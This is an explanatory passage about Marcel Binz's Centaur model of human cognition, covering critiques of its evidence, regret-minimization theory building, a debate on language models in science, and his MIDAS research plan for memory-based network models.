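The reversal result is the weakest of the three as evidence about people, because the choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model rather than from people. The horizon result is more troubling, since Centaur had trained on that task and the task was designed to measure the contrast between short and long games. It does not directly contradict the *Nature* simulation, because a model can match people on total reward and a measure of information seeking without matching their share of best choices from trial to trial. Binz and colleagues compared the first two,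 while Namazova and colleagues compared the third.

One use that Binz and colleagues proposed for Centaur was to try out experiments on it before running them on people, for instance to find the design with the largest effect. A simulator that misses known effects would be unreliable for predicting unknown ones. Binz, whom Namazova and colleagues thank for feedback, accepts the general point. According to the grant application, a good predictive fit does not guarantee human-like behavior, and one of the project's goals is to develop better tests of simulated behavior.

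### Evidence from response times and brain scans

The team also looked for signs of human-likeness beyond the choices. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain. Across nearly four million responses, a statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's and 77% using that of the domain-specific models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that predict the choices. The result therefore follows from predicting choices well, and does not show that Centaur takes time over a decision as a person does.

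The brain data came from 94 people who played the two-step task in a scanner. The team used each model's internal activity to predict activity in each region of each person's brain. They fitted the predictions on two blocks of scans and tested them on a third. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's, although neither model was trained on brain data. Participants responded with their right hand, and the predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls that hand. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Centaur's skill at predicting choices.

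A second analysis used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences, mainly to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the match between Llama and the brain's response to language. It found no damage. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference was barely significant.

Orr and colleagues argue that such correlations show only that brain and model both carry information about the task, not that they process it the same way. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily a correlation can arise. They gave general-purpose language models one example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce a similar pattern with every decision. These patterns correlated highly with human ones. But Da Pelo and colleagues compared patterns across regions, and some regions may be more active than others throughout, while Binz and colleagues predicted how each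 region's activity changed over time. The experiment is therefore more a warning about interpretation than a refutation. Orr and colleagues' objection is stronger, and the motor cortex result fits it well.

### Prediction and explanation

Many cognitive scientists doubted that Centaur explains anything, O'Grady (2025) reported in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models but conclude that Centaur lacks a theory.

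Orr and colleagues, who give the fullest argument, write that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms that rule some behavior out. ACT-R and Soar, two long-established computer models of the mind as a whole, could not produce memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict such memories if its training data contained them. If Centaur's predictions had failed, they argue, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up. Their title, a physicist's phrase for a claim too vague to be false, refers to this problem. They also criticize the *Nature* comparison for leaving out models built in ACT-R and Soar.

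In one of Binz's experiments, a study of economic games, participants had to predict the moves of either people or artificial players. Centaur was right about the people 64% of the time and about the artificial players 35% of the time. Human participants showed a similar gap. The trained model therefore does not handle every pattern equally well, but this only partly answers Orr's complaint that the method would have produced a model of some other pattern just as readily.

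Some of the objections go too far. In-context learning needs no change in weights, and Binz had used it to model human learning since his doctorate, yet Orr and colleagues deny that Centaur learns from its environment, on the grounds that its weights are fixed after training. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur performs only one task, predicting the next piece of text, so its 160 experiments count as one. This follows from counting the procedure a system uses as part of the task, and anyone who defines tasks by what participants have to do can reject it. More usefully, they observe that Centaur continues a story about someone taking part in an experiment, rather than taking part as a person does.

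Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a good fit requires Psych-101. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, information about the rewards in the two-step task. On 300 human decisions, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The researchers had to estimate these models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, whereas Centaur outputs its probabilities directly. When they withheld the current trial's reward information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The near-match therefore depended heavily on the added information and is weak evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary. It does illustrate the researchers' broader point that systems built in very different ways can make similar predictions.

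Binz has largely conceded the main objection. The grant application cites Bowers and colleagues and calls Centaur a powerful predictive system that is "not explanatory in itself". The *Nature* paper had already described turning the model into a unified theory as the next step, which Orr and colleagues consider a more cautious position than the preprint's. Binz thinks a language model trained on human choices is useful to psychology even before anyone understands how it works, because it gives an estimate of how predictable people are. Researchers can then look for an interpretable theory that predicts equally well.

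### Using Centaur to improve a theory

The *Nature* paper demonstrates this with scientific regret minimization, a method that co-author Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses an accurate but opaque model to find choices that are predictable in principle but that the current theory gets wrong. Researchers normally have to collect a very large dataset to train the opaque model. Centaur can replace that model without further training, which makes the method practical for small studies.

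The example was an experiment in which fewer than 100 participants chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0). The original researchers had considered three strategies: weighting each rating by the expert's reliability, counting the good ratings, or following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

Binz and colleagues first gave the transcripts to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain people's choices. One of its answers combined two of the strategies, proposing that people count the good ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. The team turned this into a formula and fitted it to each person. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and beat all three original strategies. Like the Bayesian criterion, this one penalizes extra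 parameters. Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula still left much predictable behavior unexplained.

They then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur's advantage was largest. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert. The tie-break rule cannot produce such choices, so the team replaced it with a weighted average:

score = σ · (expert score) + (1 − σ) · (number of good ratings)

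The expert score weights the four ratings by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most to the least reliable expert. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, represents how much a person relies on the best experts. Suppose product A has ratings of 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B has 0, 1, 1, 1. A has the higher expert score (1.125 to 0.875), but B has more good ratings (three to two). The model favors A when σ is above 0.8 and B when it is below.

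The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and psychologists can interpret it. It describes people as blending two simple strategies instead of switching between them. The team designed the formula after looking at these data and scored it on the same data, so it still needs a test on new participants. The researchers also did the key work of spotting the pattern and writing the formula themselves, a step that Binz has since tried to automate.

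## Views on AI in behavioral science and the independent group

Using machines to build theories raises the wider question of which parts of research should stay with people. Binz had already organized a debate on that question among four teams of scientists, in which each team stated a position and then replied to the others. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues posted it as a preprint in December 2023, and *PNAS* published the final version, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, in January 2025.

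### Collaborator or tool

Binz, Schulz and four others compared a language model to a research assistant or doctoral student, who can do excellent work but makes mistakes that a scientist has to catch. They saw no need for new rules because existing ones require authors to check their information, disclose their methods and take responsibility for the result. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of their contribution from notes of their meetings.

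The linguist Emily Bender, with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, rejected most of this. They argued that a language model captures which words tend to follow which, not the information a reader gets from them. They expected small, specialized tools to do better at most scientific tasks, and warned that many researchers consulting the same few models will end up with similar hypotheses. They didn't ask for new rules either, but for the opposite reason, since they thought existing norms already forbid the bad uses. For example, they regarded letting a model write a first draft as a breach of the rules against plagiarism, because nobody can trace where its sentences come from.

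Marco Marelli and colleagues took a middle position. They would allow language models in research if authors say which model they used and how, and ideally publish the prompts and replies. They also cautioned that checking a model's output may use up the time the model saves.

Bender's and Marelli's teams both criticized the comparison of language models to an assistant, because an assistant can answer for an error and learn from being corrected. The comparison is sound as advice about checking a model's work but misleading about responsibility. This flaw matters little in practice, since every team left responsibility with the human scientists.

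The disagreement with Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, both earlier co-authors of Binz's, is more fundamental. They accept that AI may one day do most scientific work well, but would still reserve two things for people. The first is choosing problems, which depends on values that change over time. For instance, scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder, and better data alone did not cause that change. The second is understanding, because basic science exists so that people can understand nature, and an accurate prediction that nobody understands does not achieve this.

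Binz's team rejected the first restriction. They would let an AI system pick topics, within ethical and legal guidelines, if it had a record of picking fruitful ones, since scientists often cannot tell in advance which topics will be fruitful. This argument is about competence and does not address Botvinick and Gershman's worry about authority. Someone has to decide what counts as fruitful before a system can have a record of picking fruitful topics. The team did not dispute the second restriction, and Binz's later attempts to get readable theories out of Centaur are consistent with it.

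Bender's team argues that using language models in place of human subjects amounts to fabricating data, an objection that applies directly to Centaur. This is a strong argument against presenting simulated answers as findings about people. It is weaker against using a model to choose between experimental designs before recruiting anyone, because people still supply the data.

Parts of the debate are now dated, because some of the skepticism rested on weaknesses of the models of the time. The introduction notes, for example, that the best ones failed to multiply two four-digit numbers when asked directly. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026), which Bergstrom co-wrote, argues that even language models that work well can make research more uniform and upset the balance of obstacles and incentives through which scientific institutions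 steer researchers' effort. Comparing a model to a good assistant does not answer this argument, because the problem arises when everyone uses the same assistant.

### The case for open models

Binz's team worried that results from commercial models can be hard to reproduce. While revising one of their papers, they could no longer reproduce their first results, probably because the provider had changed the model. They also cited Nicolas Yax and colleagues, who could not replicate their results with ChatGPT and GPT-4 after three months. Researchers who run an open-source model locally can keep the same version for as long as they need it.

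Confidentiality is another reason for an institution to run a model on its own computers, which would keep manuscripts in-house. The team saw promise in AI feedback on manuscripts, citing a study in which 57.4% of researchers found GPT-4's comments on their own papers helpful or very helpful. But manuscripts under review are usually confidential, and the US National Institutes of Health bars its reviewers from using language models.

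Binz repeated the point in the Helmholtz Munich interview *AI in Science*, saying that anything sensitive must go only to locally hosted open-source models. Binz also argued that academia cannot rely on big companies to build these models and needs its own infrastructure, and thought the hardest part would be attracting and keeping people who can build the models. Binz expected researchers to spend less time gathering information and more time verifying it, and wanted universities to teach students how the models work and how to use them responsibly.

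In the application for the group-leader post, Binz calls the move away from proprietary models an issue "close to my heart". To support that move, Binz co-wrote a 2024 tutorial with Zak Hussain, Rui Mata and Dirk Wulff, who was on Marelli's team in the debate. It shows behavioral scientists with little technical background how to use open-source models. Centaur meets only some of these aims. Researchers can run it locally and keep a fixed copy, but it is built on Llama, which Meta paid for and trained.

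### Automating the revision of theories

In the *Nature* paper, researchers used Centaur to find choices that a theory predicted incorrectly, then worked out a better formula themselves. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) also automated the second step, working out the better formula.

Suppose a person picks product A, to which the current formula gave a probability of 0.3 and Centaur gave 0.8. The negative log-likelihood of this choice is 1.20 under the formula and 0.22 under Centaur. The difference of 0.98 is the formula's regret, and it suggests that the formula is missing something. If Centaur had also given the choice a probability of 0.3, the regret would be zero and there would be no reason to change the formula, since the person may simply have chosen unpredictably. When there is regret, a reasoning model revises the formula to reduce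 it.

Binz and co-authors tried this on a task in which people choose between options that differ on several attributes. The resulting models remained interpretable and predicted behavior at the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how inconsistent people are.

That is as good a result as one task can give, but it covers only one task, of a kind for which psychologists already had good formulas. The method also depends on Centaur predicting people accurately. On the card-sorting test, Centaur predicted people less well than a specialized model did, so a small gap between a formula and Centaur there would give false confidence in the formula.

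*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of how people and AI work together, had presented the manual version as a template because the researchers used Centaur to improve their own theory and did not simply accept a machine's decision. The automated version loses part of that arrangement, but it still produces a formula that a psychologist can read and test, so it need not conflict with Botvinick and Gershman's demand for human understanding.

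Others have since automated more of the process. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), which Thomas Griffiths co-wrote, presents AutoCog, a system that proposes theories and also designs and runs the experiments to test them. When the researchers gave it simulated choices, AutoCog recovered the strategies behind them, including unconventional ones, which is evidence that it does more than repeat theories from its language model's training text. AutoCog also proposed a new theory that people become less sensitive to a feature as its value rises, so a step from 1 to 2 counts for more than a step from 8 to 9.

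### AI agents and the Core Cognition group

By late 2026, AI had also changed how Binz works. In *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, a 13 November 2026 interview from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Binz says models became markedly better at programming and scientific work around the turn of the year. Binz now writes hardly any code, and instead describes the task to an AI assistant and checks the result. A single researcher can do some jobs that used to require a team.

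Binz gives the example of harmonizing data from different experiments, the kind of work that went into Psych-101. Binz says that AI agents make fewer mistakes at this than people, because people may be only half concentrating and an agent will check everything five times if necessary. Binz still wants the agents' work checked, since glitches happen. Marelli's team had feared that checking might use up all the time saved. Binz's experience suggests that it has not, at least for routine work, though this is one scientist's account and the interview gives no error rates.

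Binz gave the interview as head of Core Cognition, a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Binz had earlier been a postdoc under Schulz at the institute, and applied for the post while at Helmholtz Munich. In two adverts dated 24 June 2026, *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026) and *PhD students* (2026), the institute sought recruits for the group, with an expected start of 1 October. It offered doctoral students at least four years of funding and the postdoc up to six.

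Core Cognition states on its website that it aims to develop a unified theory of human cognition, in the form of models that simulate, predict and explain behavior. It divides the work into building these models, using them to learn about people, and finding practical uses for them. *Marcel Binz*, a short Helmholtz profile, suggests that health researchers could use them to examine how people behave under psychological stress.

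The adverts list four research directions: foundation models of human cognition, behavior in natural settings such as conversations and games, automated scientific discovery, and AI alignment. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The adverts don't describe a specific alignment project. Binz has co-authored a study of alignment in another sense, which compared how neural networks and people represent images.

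The adverts also ask for skill with programming tools such as Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic. This is a little awkward because Binz wants science to move away from proprietary models. The conflict is limited, since anyone can inspect and rerun a finished program whichever tool wrote it, but the problem of confidential data remains.

Binz still seems to think of AI as a collaborator. In *Between Fascination and Responsibility* (2026), the Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen announced that he would give a public talk titled "AI as a Research Partner" on 25 November.

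### A plan to put memory into the model

Binz describes his plans for this research in most detail in his application to the European Research Council's 2026 call for Starting Grants, which proposes a five-year project called MIDAS, hosted by Helmholtz Munich. The project responds to the criticism that Centaur predicts behavior without explaining it. Binz would build explicit assumptions about memory, learning and planning into a network, fit different versions to Psych-101, and see which assumptions help in which tasks.

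Llama and most other language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each piece of its input into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The value holds content, and the key labels it. The network compares the current query with the keys of all the earlier pieces and retrieves the values whose keys match best. Unlike in human memory, everything in the input remains equally accessible, however long ago it appeared.

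Binz proposes to use a simpler variant called linear attention. It drops the step that converts the matches into proportions, and this makes it possible to keep a single running memory and update it piece by piece. Forgetting then takes one extra symbol:

Wₜ = λWₜ₋₁ + VₜKₜᵀ

Wₜ is a table of numbers that holds the memory after step t, and Wₜ₋₁ is the memory one step earlier. Vₜ is the new value and Kₜ the new key, both written as columns. The raised T turns the key into a row, so VₜKₜᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the value with each number in the key. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept at each step. To read the memory, the network multiplies it by the current query, Qₜ.

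Suppose the network stores a payoff of 7 points and nothing else under a similar key. A fully matching query returns 7 at first. With λ = 0.9, the trace keeps 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its strength after ten steps, so the same query returns about 2.4. After 20 steps it returns about 0.85. With λ = 1, the trace keeps its full strength.

There are two further additions to memory. Instead of starting empty, the memory can start with a learned store of general knowledge, W₀ = S. And a gate can replace the fixed λ:

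Wₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Wₜ₋₁ + VₜKₜᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the old memory is multiplied by the corresponding number in Gₜ, which depends on the context. A gated network could keep the rules of a game while quickly dropping outdated payoffs.

This partly answers Orr's objection that nothing in Centaur rules out memories that get easier to recall with time. When λ is below 1, a trace fades unless the network stores the item again. But other parts of the network might learn to compensate for the fading, so the equation restricts one component more firmly than it restricts the model's behavior.

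### Learning and planning

The basic update is a form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between things that occur together. Binz wants to compare it with learning from errors, the idea behind the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning from 1972:

Wₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Wₜ₋₁ + αₜ(Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ)Kₜᵀ

Wₜ₋₁Kₜ is what the memory already returns for this key, so the bracket contains the prediction error, and αₜ sets how strongly the network corrects it. Suppose the memory returns 4 for a slot machine that now pays 5. Without forgetting, the Hebbian rule adds the new payoff to the old and returns 9 next time. With α = 0.5, the error rule moves halfway and returns 4.5. A third version would directly calculate the memory that minimizes the error instead of taking one step towards it.

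To plan, the network would pass its activity through the same layer several times before responding. Binz rules out the written reasoning that many language models use because it would be too slow to fit on this scale. He would compare networks that do not plan this way with ones that take a fixed number of steps and ones that adapt the number to the problem.

### Telling the candidates apart

This yields many candidate models, some of which overlap. A gate with every entry fixed at 0.9 is the same as forgetting with λ = 0.9, so a gated model can always fit the data at least as well as a forgetting one. A better fit alone would therefore be weak evidence about human memory.

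One remedy in the plan is to compare models by their evidence, the probability a model gives to the data when averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand:

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|M,θ) p(θ|M) dθ

Here D is the data, M the model and θ its parameters. This average penalizes flexibility. For example, suppose that in one model a person picks left or right at random, while another allows any fixed probability of picking left, with all values equally plausible. If the person goes left five times in ten, the evidence favors the random model by about 2.7 to 1, although the flexible model can fit the record equally well. If the person goes left nine times, it favors the flexible model by about 9 to 1. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for large networks, and the project aims in part to find out whether approximations are good enough.

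Binz would also run model recovery studies. In these, a researcher generates artificial choices from a model with a known mechanism, such as forgetting, and checks whether the comparison selects that model from the candidates. If it selects the gated model instead, the experiments or the scoring method cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, and the same comparison on human data would be uninformative. Researchers do this routinely with small models but, according to Binz, have never done it on the scale of MIDAS. This check may be the most important part of the plan, because without it a model with "memory" in its equations could be as hard to interpret as Centaur.

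The remaining tests cover how a model behaves when it makes its own choices, which Namazova and colleagues had shown to be a weakness of Centaur. Binz wants to expand CogBench from ten behavioral effects to 40 or 50, and to score models on how many they reproduce and how closely the effect sizes match those in people. Such a list contains only effects that scientists have already noticed, so Binz also proposes a test that does not need a list. Researchers would feed a human's and a model's sequences of choices into an untrained network with random connections, then measure how similar the resulting internal activity is. The method has worked for generated images and text, but hardly anyone has tried it on behavior.

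In his group-leader application, Binz proposes another route to explanation, examining the inner workings of Centaur as it stands. He wants to use sparse autoencoders, networks that describe another network's activity using a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning. He aims to interpret every neuron in Centaur and so build a "cognitive atlas" from which researchers could infer what processes a participant was using. That inference needs an extra step, because a feature may help Centaur predict a person's choice without corresponding to anything in that person.

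### Beyond the laboratory

The last part of MIDAS moves from experiments to everyday behavior. Binz plans to model conversations using existing records, such as online forums and political debates, and to ask how much they reveal about memory or reasoning. Another project would add vision and use recorded play in a 3D game, of which Binz says more than 100,000 hours are already available.

Data on other computer activities either do not exist or are held by companies. Binz therefore proposes a workshop to design a shared dataset covering games, software tools and experiments. He thinks building it would be too much work for one lab. The first invitations would go to contributors to Psych-101 and Psych-201. Psych-201 is still under way and, according to the proposal, already involves around 100 people.
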